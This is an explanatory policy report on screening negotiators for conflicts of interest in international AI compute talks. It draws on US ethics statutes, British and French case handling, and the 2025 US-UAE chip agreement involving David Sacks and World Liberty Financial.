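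The American system depends heavily on officials reporting their own interests. Ethics lawyers compare an official's disclosure form with her duties, but they don't normally see her brokerage account. Section 208 also covers only interests she knows about, so she may prefer not to ask what a private fund owns. The ethics office should ask the fund's manager directly.

Failures to handle conflicts of interest rarely end in court. An August copy of TRAC, a research service that shows prosecution counts beside the text of the U.S. Code, listed two prosecutions under section 208 for fiscal 2026. It is unclear from this count alone whether most officials comply or investigators seldom find out when they don't.

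### One candidate and two agreements

Suppose the United States wants an engineer to lead talks on compute. She owns $40,000 of shares in a listed chip maker and has $100,000 in a venture fund. The fund has equal stakes in 20 start-ups, one of which trains large AI models. Her husband works for a cloud company but owns none of its stock.

One possible agreement would let the chip maker sell 100,000 chips to another country, where the cloud company would run them. Under American ethics rules, whether an international agreement involves specific parties depends on the case, but an agreement that names two companies and one sale probably does. The limit on her shares would then be $15,000, so she would have to sell $25,000 worth, get a waiver or stay out of the negotiations.

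Her husband's job is the bigger problem. Section 208 applies only if the deal would directly affect his pay or position, not just his employer's profits. But a separate federal rule on impartiality covers matters in which a spouse's employer is a party. She should normally stay out unless her agency decides that its need for her outweighs doubts about her impartiality. The venture fund doesn't matter here unless the sale would affect one of its start-ups.

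The other agreement would cap every training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. It names no companies, but only a few could reach the cap, so the talks would probably count as a particular matter affecting a class. She could keep $25,000 of the chip maker's shares but would have to sell $15,000 worth. Her husband's employer would not be a party, so his job would create a conflict only if the cap directly threatened that job, for example if he ran the division that rents out training clusters.

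The venture fund now matters because the cap would affect the start-up that trains large models. Her indirect stake in that company is only $5,000, but the exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded securities, and the fund isn't publicly traded. She would have to sell her stake in the fund, which its manager may not allow, or get a waiver, which would be reasonable for such a small amount.

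| Interest | Sale that names the companies | General compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 of chip shares | Sell $25,000 worth, get a waiver or stay out | Sell $15,000 worth, get a waiver or stay out |
| $100,000 in the venture fund | Probably no conflict | Sell, get a waiver or stay out |
| Husband's job at the cloud company | Normally stay out unless the agency authorises her | Usually no conflict |

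So she could lead the talks on the cap after selling some shares and getting one waiver. For the talks on the sale, the government should probably find another lead and use her as an adviser on questions that don't affect the cloud company.

A third agreement might set only general principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. Section 208 would probably not apply to it, and she could keep all her investments.

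The dollar limits don't measure what she stands to gain or lose. Suppose the sale would raise the chip maker's share price by 1 per cent, while the cap would lower it by 10 per cent because customers would need fewer chips. On $40,000 of shares, she would gain $400 from the sale or lose $4,000 from the cap. Yet the rules let her keep more shares while negotiating the cap than while negotiating the sale. The usual justification is that an official can favour one named company more easily than a whole class, but that is a weak argument when the class has only three companies. It would be safer for her to sell all the chip shares in both cases. The government can let an official defer capital gains tax on a sale that ethics rules require, though special government employees don't qualify.

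### The bar on becoming Trade Representative

A stricter rule applies to the US Trade Representative. *19 USC 2171* bars people from serving as Representative or as a deputy if they have "directly represented, aided, or advised a foreign entity" in a trade negotiation or trade dispute with the United States. A foreign entity here means a foreign government or political party.

The bar applies regardless of the amount of money involved, never expires, and can't be lifted by selling assets. That makes sense if the concern is that a candidate may still be loyal to a former client or know its confidential information. But it also rules out some of the people who know the most about trade talks.

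Successive administrations have denied that the bar binds the president. The question arose in 1996 over whether Charlene Barshefsky, the acting Trade Representative, could take the job permanently. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Statute Governing Appointment of United States Trade Representative* (1996) concluded that the bar intruded on the president's appointment power and had no legal effect.

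The Justice Department took the same view in *Appointment of United States Trade Representative* (2017), and also read the bar narrowly. A nominee had worked on two cases about antidumping or countervailing duties, which are tariffs on unfairly cheap or subsidised goods. The department found that neither case was a trade negotiation, and that neither was a trade dispute with the United States while he worked on it. Senators can still refuse to confirm a nominee for having advised a foreign government, so the bar may have more political than legal force.

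It would also miss many people who negotiate over compute. Suppose a lawyer helped the Emirati government bargain for American chips in a trade negotiation. The text of the law would bar her from becoming Trade Representative but would let her become Treasury secretary and lead the talks with China. A lawyer who had advised a foreign chip company on the company's own behalf would not be barred at all. A government that wants to keep out former advisers to foreign states should apply the rule to whoever leads the talks, whatever office they hold.

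### Matt Clifford and the Bletchley summit

Britain relies more on conditions it negotiates with each person. Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who start technology companies. In August 2023 he became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* called him "one of the only private sector representatives" in such a diplomatic role, but did not mention conflicts of interest. He was on sabbatical from his firm and, by his own account, led the negotiations.

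The results mattered to AI companies. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford told MPs that 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI risks and that nine developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before release. One of the hardest subjects had been whether developers should release models for anyone to download and change. AI start-ups have a commercial interest in the answer, and Clifford's firm invested in start-ups.

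A more direct connection was that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Byline Times is a campaigning outlet, and nothing published suggests that the investment changed what Clifford negotiated. The testing agreement was, if anything, a burden on companies like DeepMind. But outsiders had too little information at the time to judge whether the investment had influenced him.

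Clifford was the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. While he was preparing the summit, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) listed his directorship of Entrepreneur First, but the agency did not publish its board members' personal shareholdings. The science department took a similar approach to Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the government's AI taskforce. Munby (2023), the department's top civil servant, told a House of Lords committee that she had reviewed his holdings in detail, but that their written agreement was commercially sensitive and would stay private.

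The department (DSIT) first published Clifford's interests on 10 October 2024, eleven months after the summit, in its *Response* (2024) to an information request. It withheld the value of his shares and had no count of the conflicts it had identified.

### What Britain did better in 2025

The conditions were much more detailed when Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists direct investments in about 40 companies, including the San Francisco Compute Company, which helps customers buy time on AI chips. The list doesn't give the dates of these investments.

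The conditions covered any company with a significant part of its business in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure. He could not make new investments in such companies, and had to stay out of public procurement decisions and matters in which he had a financial interest. He also agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than it was worth when he signed the agreement. DSIT recorded the sale by 24 February, six weeks after his appointment.

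The price cap would be useful for a chip negotiator. If her stake is worth $100,000 when she is appointed and $130,000 when she sells it, the cap limits her to $100,000, so she has no reason to push the price up before the sale. But the buyer then gets $130,000 of shares for $100,000, so the government should check who the buyer is, or let her sell at the market price and require her to hand over the gain.

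According to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI*, the public register still omitted Clifford's unpaid seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, an AI investment fund, although he had reportedly told the department about it. He said he had attended no board meetings and had not advised on any AI company. The register also omitted the companies in which Entrepreneur First owned stakes. Democracy for Sale obtained that list through an information request and counted 449 companies, as *Revealed* reports. The self-reporting seems to have worked, and the weak point was the department's decision on what to publish.

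### When recusal was not enough

Clifford was still chair of ARIA when he accepted a job at the AI company Anthropic in 2026. According to the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed with him in August that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it.

The job became public on 2 September. Two days later, Commons science committee chair Chi Onwurah called it a "clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September and announced it the next day. Stan (2026) wrote in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards lasted five days after the job became public.

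Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal. McDonald described a review of the process in reply, but did not say when a conflict would be too significant. McDonald also added conditions for the two months until Clifford was due to leave. For example, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on its use of the safeguards.

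ARIA funds research and doesn't negotiate treaties, but the same test would help in choosing a negotiator. If a government needs a page of exceptions and a report every two weeks to keep someone in a post, it should probably appoint someone else. It should also publish the conditions before the appointment takes effect. Clifford had already resigned when the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked for the assessment to be published.

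### Jobs after the talks

A cooling-off period limits what officials may do after they leave, so that a future employer has less to gain from hiring them. In the United States these limits are in section 207 of title 18:

- A former official may never represent someone else before the government on a matter with specific parties that she worked on personally and substantially.
- For two years, she may not do so on such matters that were under her responsibility in her last year.
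- Senior officials may not lobby their former department on any subject for one year. Cabinet members face a broader ban for two years.
- For one year, someone who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation may not use certain confidential information from it to advise others about it while it continues.
- Senior officials may not represent or advise a foreign government in its dealings with the United States for one year. For a former Trade Representative, the ban is for life.

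None of these rules stops a negotiator from joining a chip designer the day after she leaves and advising it behind the scenes on most subjects. The protection for confidential information covers only treaties, meaning agreements that need the Senate's consent, and trade negotiations, meaning talks under particular trade laws. A political commitment on chips would probably be neither, but a government can cover it by writing a longer restriction into the negotiator's appointment.

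Britain has used advice and conditions set case by case. For ten weeks after leaving his adviser's post, Clifford could not give investment advice to Entrepreneur First, though the department could lift the restriction early. Acoba, the committee that advised former ministers and senior officials on new jobs, considered both their inside information and their access to government. In its *Advice Letter* on former prime minister Rishi Sunak's job with Anthropic, the committee warned that the company could appear to gain unfair access to the government. Sunak could not lobby the government for Anthropic, and another former minister, Tom Tugendhat, received a two-year lobbying ban for his job with an AI company, according to Bicer's (2026) *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*.

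When Sunak's former aide Liam Booth-Smith also joined Anthropic, Acoba thought that a gap of more than eleven months and a change of government had reduced the value of what he knew. Some information about compute does go out of date that fast. At the growth rate Ansari gives, frontier training compute more than triples in eleven months, so a confidential figure for the largest planned model would be obsolete. But a negotiator also knows which inspections her government would accept if pressed, and that knowledge may stay valuable until the talks end. Her cooling-off period should therefore start when the negotiation ends, even if she leaves before then.

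### Cédric O and the French transparency authority

In France, a former minister who wants to take a private job within three years of leaving office must first ask an independent body, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP). The HATVP examines whether the job is compatible with the person's former duties, and can approve it, forbid it or attach conditions.

Cédric O was France's digital minister until 2022, and HATVP reviewed his later jobs one at a time. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) gave an opinion on his move to Artefact, a consultancy that works on AI. HATVP issued a separate opinion on a training business the same day. Of two more opinions in 2024, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) came 24 days after the request, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) came 58 days after.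 A company that wants to hire a former negotiator can easily wait that long, so the check is a small burden even when the job is approved.

O also co-founded Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of large AI models, as he testified to a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. He has since started another AI company. A biography from the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, shows that he was a non-executive co-founder of Mistral while he was a member of the national committee of AI experts. Screening him when he left government would not settle that second conflict, because he returned as an adviser on the committee, so the government has to screen people again when they return.

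Some French MPs doubt that HATVP is strict enough. In the 2025–26 session, one told the Assemblée nationale that HATVP's decisions could seem too permissive. The MP cited a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in and adviser to a well-known AI company, and had lobbied EU institutions for it. The MP didn't name the former minister, but the description resembles O. A permissive decision may still be a good one, because France wants experienced people to build AI companies and a total ban on such moves would make ministers harder to recruit.

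HATVP has two advantages for talks on compute: it is separate from the ministry that may want to keep a valuable expert, and it publishes opinions on named people. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) also lists foreign influence among the risks the authority examines when certain officials change jobs. A negotiator who joined a company owned by the other side's government would clearly raise that risk.

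But the former minister has to report each new job, and HATVP then has to check whether he obeys its conditions. An MP asked in an earlier session of the Assemblée nationale how it could really do that without more resources. If a former negotiator quietly advises a chip company on a subject HATVP told him to avoid, HATVP will probably first learn of it from a newspaper. France could require the new employer to confirm every six months that the former official has kept to the conditions, which would at least give someone else a duty to report.

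## The US-UAE chip agreement of 2025 as a test of the screening rules

In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly struck the deal, was still a partner in a venture capital firm. Four months earlier, an investment vehicle backed by the leading Emirati official in the talks had agreed to buy almost half of a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Donald Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Under American ethics rules, Sacks sold some of his investments and received waivers for others, but the rules barely applied to the Emirati purchase.

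### What the two governments agreed

On 15 May, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres there, starting with 1 gigawatt. The campus falls under a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American firms would help run it. The Emirates promised to keep the chips from reaching unapproved users. They also promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own, according to the White House account in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

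The Commerce Department's announcement gave no number of chips. The well-known figure of 500,000 comes from two unnamed sources, who told Reuters that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips every year from 2025, perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) describes a deal for 500,000 chips without mentioning a yearly quota. If the quota is yearly and runs through 2030, the total would be 3 million chips.

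The yearly figure is more plausible. The Times cites analysts who estimated that Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from the sales. If the total were 500,000 chips, that would be $400,000 a chip, far more than such chips cost. If it were 3 million, it would be about $67,000 a chip. The size of the campus also fits the yearly figure. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND estimated in The National (2025) that it could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which is five years' supply at 500,000 a year.

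Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, spoke for the Emirates when the governments announced the deal. He also controls G42, so he represented the state while his own company stood to receive a fifth of the chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke for the United States. The Times reports that Sacks flew to the Middle East and struck the deal, while a spokeswoman for Nvidia called Lutnick the company's primary contact for chip sales abroad. It is unclear which of the two had final authority.

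The framework was probably a political commitment rather than a treaty. The UAE Embassy's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "joint commitments" and a working group to be set up within 30 days, but neither government called the framework a treaty in its announcement. The working group first held an interagency meeting in March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The UAE could not count on any chips until the Commerce Department licensed them.

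### What Washington licensed and what arrived

The Commerce Department had issued the first licences by October 2025, but none for G42, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The National (2025). In November it let G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of what G42 had reportedly expected for one year.

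On 8 May 2026, the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced in Washington that the first chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many. He expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus to start up "very soon", Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reported. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt needs about 500,000 chips, so 200 megawatts would need about 100,000.

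On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for most of the main buyers. The rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), covers three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.

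The department also said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company that Tahnoon also backs. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the change left no room for debate within the administration (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*). Reviewing licences individually had at least given officials a regular chance to ask who would benefit.

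### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups. He advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, which allowed him to stay at the firm. He said this was exactly the arrangement he had requested.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, issued Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Sacks and Craft had already sold more than $200 million of such assets, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. The sales included his shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood, and he had begun to sell his stakes in about 90 venture funds, according to The Daily Hodl (2025).

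Sacks kept private shares in digital asset companies worth less than 3.8 per cent of his total investment assets, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Warrington judged what remained "not so substantial" as to affect his work. The percentage doesn't show how much the shares were worth. They would be worth less than $7.6 million if Sacks had $200 million of investments, and less than $38 million if he had $1 billion.

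A separate waiver dealt with AI. The White House said that Sacks had sold or started selling "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that could raise a conflict of interest, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The Times also dates this waiver to March, but Axios (2025) reported in mid-June, four weeks after the Emirati deal, that a White House memo on these sales had just appeared online.

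The Times found 708 technology investments in Sacks's filings, held directly or through Craft, and counted 449 of them as related to AI. One of the waivers classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the rest as software or hardware companies, although those 438 advertised AI products or services or had AI in their names. According to the waiver, many of the software companies did not yet make material use of AI in their core business, but many probably would later.

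The White House's 99 per cent and the Times's 449 companies can both be right, because the White House measured sales within a group of companies it had itself judged risky, while the Times counted every company that presented itself as an AI business. Neither figure shows how much money Sacks still had at stake. A count gives a tiny holding in a failing start-up the same weight as a large one in a defence contractor.

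### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

The Trump and Witkoff families founded the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial. It issues USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar). In May 2025 Witkoff's son Zach announced in Dubai that MGX would use USD1 for a $2 billion investment. MGX was buying a stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026), although The Decoder describes the money as going into World Liberty.

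World Liberty could still profit from the payment. A stablecoin issuer typically holds a dollar in reserve for each token and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent interest, $2 billion in reserve would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

A larger connection became public in early 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that a vehicle backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration. Trump's son Eric signed the deal. *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* (Jaramillo, 2026) reports that $187 million of the money went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities, and that two senior officers of companies backed by Tahnoon joined World Liberty's board. The deal had already been signed when MGX chose USD1, which World Liberty issued.

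Trump has since reported $263 million of income from the sale of the stake, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

### What the officials and companies reply

Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that the "conflict of interest narrative is false". She said that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirati deal. Liz Huston, speaking for the White House, said that he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he had sold the interest or received a waiver. Sacks said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". That may well be true, and it is an argument against the idea that he took the job to get rich, but it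 doesn't show whether the companies he kept stakes in gained from his work.

Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Hoffman made the narrower claim that the office had determined he should sell some types of AI investment but could keep others. The cryptocurrency waiver states that the White House consulted the office, but that the decision was the White House's to make. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier. By May its acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative, so another of Trump's negotiators controlled the main outside check on Sacks.

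Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Waivers are routine for part-time advisers, but she considered the breadth of these highly unusual.

On World Liberty, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. Warrington said that Witkoff did not take part in official matters that could affect his finances and had divested from World Liberty. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, confirmed the Emirati investment but said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in it. He called any link to the chip decisions "100% false" and said the company made the deal because it was good for business.

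Officials also made a serious policy case for selling the chips. Lutnick argued that American companies would run the data centres and that the agreement had strong guarantees against diversion. Sacks wanted other countries to build on American technology because he thought export bans sent customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In July 2026 the Commerce Department added that the Emirates had helped the United States against Iran and had invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy.

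Opponents feared that China would gain access to the chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner against Iran doesn't prove that a country can keep a data centre secure. People with no financial stake in the deal could reasonably take either side of this argument.

### What nobody has shown

Much of this account is based on documents and on-the-record statements. World Liberty confirmed the investment, Trump disclosed his income from the sale, and the Commerce Department published its favourable treatment of G42 and MGX. Other parts are based on newspaper reporting. The Journal used company documents and unnamed sources to report how the sellers divided the money, and cited people familiar with the matter when it reported that Tahnoon was pressing for chips. The Times cited people who knew of the White House discussions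 when it reported that the size of the deal had alarmed Sacks's colleagues.

Nobody has shown that anyone exchanged chips for money. Proving it would take a message, a witness or other evidence that one deal depended on the other. The order of events is suspicious, but it can't prove a bargain. Neither can the agreement's terms, since an honest negotiator could have accepted them.

Some of the evidence weighs against an exchange. Emirati officials began lobbying for chips in the last two years of Joe Biden's presidency, so their interest in chips did not depend on a stake in World Liberty. Humain received its approval on the same day as G42, which suggests a wider policy towards the Gulf. The war with Iran is a plausible but incomplete reason for the easier rules of July 2026, since Israel fought in the same war and is not in the favoured export group. The Emirates are also the only member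 of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to Freifeld.

### Where the screening steps worked and where they failed

Sacks listed his companies in enough detail for reporters to count them, which is more than Britain published about Matt Clifford before the Bletchley summit. But his public filings left out the value of his remaining AI and cryptocurrency stakes and the dates of his sales. Disclosure was much weaker for World Liberty. Section 208, the main conflict-of-interest statute, did not cover the interests of an adult son like Zach Witkoff. Trump's disclosure of the sale came out in June 2026, thirteen months after the chip deal.

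The next step is to compare those interests with the agenda. The White House sorted Sacks's companies by how much they used AI, which makes sense for someone working on AI policy in general. For a chip deal, a more useful test would have been whether they sold chips or would rent computing power in Abu Dhabi. A start-up that sells AI accounting software would gain little from a data centre there, so the figure of 449 probably overstates his conflict of interest in this deal.

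The same comparison would have missed World Liberty, because the company doesn't make chips or run data centres. Section 208 probably wouldn't cover it either, because a licence for G42 doesn't directly change the value of a stablecoin company. Screeners would have found the connection only by listing the other side's investments as well as their own official's. Tahnoon would then have appeared twice, as the man asking for chips and as the backer of a company that had paid the president's family. A government should add this check whenever its counterpart controls a large investment fund.

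Selling was the right remedy for Sacks's stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. All three are among the eight companies that gained licence-free access in July 2026, so the sales removed some of his clearest interests in the agreement. But without the sale dates, an outsider can't tell whether he still held any of these stakes when he negotiated it.

The waivers were less suitable. Craft's interests counted as Sacks's own, so any new investment by the firm could create a new conflict. Glue, a start-up on whose board Sacks sat, announced $20 million of funding in October 2025, some of it from Craft. Hoffman said the funding dated from the previous year and the rules allowed Sacks to stay on the board. The government could have used Sacks as an adviser and had someone without an investment firm negotiate. It could not have applied section 208 to Trump, because the statute exempts the president.

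The public learned of the Emirati stake more than a year after Eric Trump signed. If it had been public in May 2025, Congress could have asked about it before G42 received its approval in November.

The government will soon have to repeat the check. G42 plans to become an American company owned mostly by American investors, according to people who spoke to the Journal. An official with money in a fund that buys into G42 before April 2027 will have a direct interest in how Washington treats the company. The July rule gives the commerce secretary 30 days to decide whether to add an applicant to the approved list, which is a short time to trace a private fund's investors.

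### How Sacks's role ended

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down because he had used up his 130 days as a special government employee, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. His departure did not result from any finding about his investments. He became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, where he can recommend policy on a wider range of subjects. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were also joining the council, according to Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days*.

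Official scrutiny has been slight. On 5 May 2025, ten days before the chip deal, Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics whether it had supported the cryptocurrency waiver. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the Emirati arrangements looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, replied that he had not discussed the chips with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives.

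A lawsuit filed on 22 October 2026 could force more disclosure. A Circle shareholder, suing on the company's behalf, alleges that the World Liberty and Binance investments broke the constitutional ban on officials accepting benefits from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it had no part in bringing the case. In late November, Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw was still arguing that subpoenas and sworn testimony could reveal more about the Emirati purchase.

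## Company executives and experts on national delegations

David Sacks kept his position at an investment firm, but the ethics statutes applied to him because he was also an official. Governments also bring people to negotiations who work for companies with a stake in the result. An engineer employed by a chip designer may sit near the lead negotiator, but most of the rules written for officials don't cover her.

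### Why governments bring company people

The main reason for including company executives and experts on a delegation is their technical knowledge. Negotiators who want chips to report their location, for example, need to know how a smuggler could defeat the tracking and how much the tracking would add to the price. Most of the people who can tell them work for the firm that designs the chips.

Companies also hold the sales records that a government would start from when counting chips, and those records may be wrong. NDTV Profit (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia, in a tally for the US government, understated its sales to the Singapore firm Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips. In the chip-counting treaty described earlier, a 1 per cent margin of error let a country with 500,000 chips hide 5,000 of them, so this error would be ten times as large. According to Observer, Nvidia's chief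 executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company counted every processor at Megaspeed. Officials would struggle to judge which account is right without an Nvidia engineer's help, but then Nvidia would be checking its own records.

Companies also have to carry out much of what states agree, and an engineer can warn a delegation early that a clause won't work. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require customers to use software that tracks its chips, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Before that, a former congressional staffer told Reuters that Nvidia was seen as a leading opponent of the Chip Security Act, a bill to require such tracking. An Nvidia engineer advising a delegation on a tracking clause at that time would probably have known more about it than anyone else in the delegation, while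 her employer was opposing a similar rule at home.

### Five levels of access

A government can let company people into a negotiation to different degrees. The table runs from the least influence to the most.

| Access | What the company person can do | What the employer may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outside consultation | Answer officials' questions and send in comments | Which subjects interest the officials |
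| Cleared trade adviser | Read confidential drafts after a security check, and comment on them | The text under negotiation |
| Observer | Sit in on sessions without speaking for anyone | How the other side argues and what it resists |
| Delegation member | Join the delegation's own meetings and help to write its proposals | The state's position and often its next move |
| Authorised speaker | Speak for the state on a particular subject | All of this, with a chance to shape the concessions |

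The order is approximate. An adviser who comments on drafts for a year may change the agreement more than an observer who attends the final week. An executive who has direct access to the head of government may be able to influence the agreement without holding any of these roles.

### American delegations to the ITU

The United States has long taken company representatives to meetings of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The U.S. Code, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the State Department's communications office to keep informed of companies' "interests and problems" and help get their concerns considered promptly.

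The department does much of this through the International Telecommunication Advisory Committee. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that manages the federal government's use of radio, says that each company normally has one member and that the State Department may accept or reject the committee's advice. Members of the public, including foreign nationals, may attend and take part in its meetings. Open meetings make it easier for companies to challenge each other's claims, but the government can't safely discuss its fallback positions in them.

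Some company people then join the delegation itself. Under guidelines from March 1979, the State Department has to publish lists of the delegations that include them. The lists for 1992–93 and 1995 show how much the mix varied:

| Meeting | Officials | Private advisers |
|---|---|---|
| ITU advisory group on standards, January 1995 | 4 | 11 |
| ITU study group on tariffs and accounting, March 1995 | 1 | 4 |
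| Civil aviation meeting on communications, March–April 1995 | 9 | 1 |
| General conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, September 1992 | 25 | 1 |

The tariff meeting is the most worrying of these. It dealt with the principles for charging for international telephone calls and dividing the money between phone companies. According to the State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1996), one government official attended with four company representatives, two of them from AT&T, so AT&T had more people on the American delegation than the government did.

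A compute cap would have a similar purpose to the nuclear agency's rules, but companies would hold most of the knowledge, as they do in telecommunications. A government sending 25 officials to such talks would need to find that many who understood the subject. Even for radio, keeping enough government employees who can negotiate is one of the difficulties of preparing for a conference, according to a review by NTIA.

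The published lists are useful but come out late. The list that begins with meetings in January 1995 was published in December 1996, long after a rival company could have objected to AT&T's two seats before the meeting. The lists give each person's name and usually a job title and employer, but not their shareholdings or what they worked on.

### When a private delegate speaks for the country

Industry members of national delegations have sometimes done more than advise. In September 1992, the US representative at an ITU study group was Otto Gusella, the director of a trade association for telephone companies, according to the State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1994). His alternate was a State Department engineer. At the January 1995 meeting, Gusella was again one of the private advisers.

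A telephone company employee who speaks for the United States is doing an official's job, and so could break section 208, the criminal statute on financial interests. Congress removed that risk for private members of US delegations to international telecommunications meetings if the government has specifically designated them to speak for the country. A note to the U.S. Code, reproduced by PocketLaw, exempts them from section 208, the section 207 limits on jobs after government, and sections 203 and 205, which restrict officials from representing other people before the government.

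The exemption gives the most influential company delegate an unusual degree of legal protection. The practical argument for it is that if the only person who understands a signalling standard works for AT&T, an official speaking in her place would have to read out her notes and keep asking her what to say. But the exemption covers only telecommunications meetings, so a chip engineer who spoke for the United States in talks on compute would probably need a waiver of section 208.

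Congress has also taken the opposite approach, requiring the US representative on one international council to be a government officer or employee (OpenJurist, *16 USC 972a*). The law sets no such condition for the representative's alternates, who may number up to three. That is a better model for compute because an outside expert could sit beside the representative while an official remained answerable for what the delegation said.

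### What Grace Koh told the Senate

Companies may have done most of their work before a delegation reaches the conference. Grace Koh, who led the US delegation to the ITU's 2019 radio conference, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March about the 2027 conference in Shanghai. In *Written Testimony of Grace Koh* (Koh, 2026), she said that government and industry experts develop the American positions together, and that the United States does well when it starts preparing early and settles the main questions before the conference opens. She added that the resulting rules can shape markets for decades.

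If negotiating positions form at home, checking for conflicts of interest on the day the delegation leaves is too late. A company that has spent two years shaping a proposal can get what it wants without sending anyone to Shanghai. The government should therefore ask executives and experts about their interests when it first consults them.

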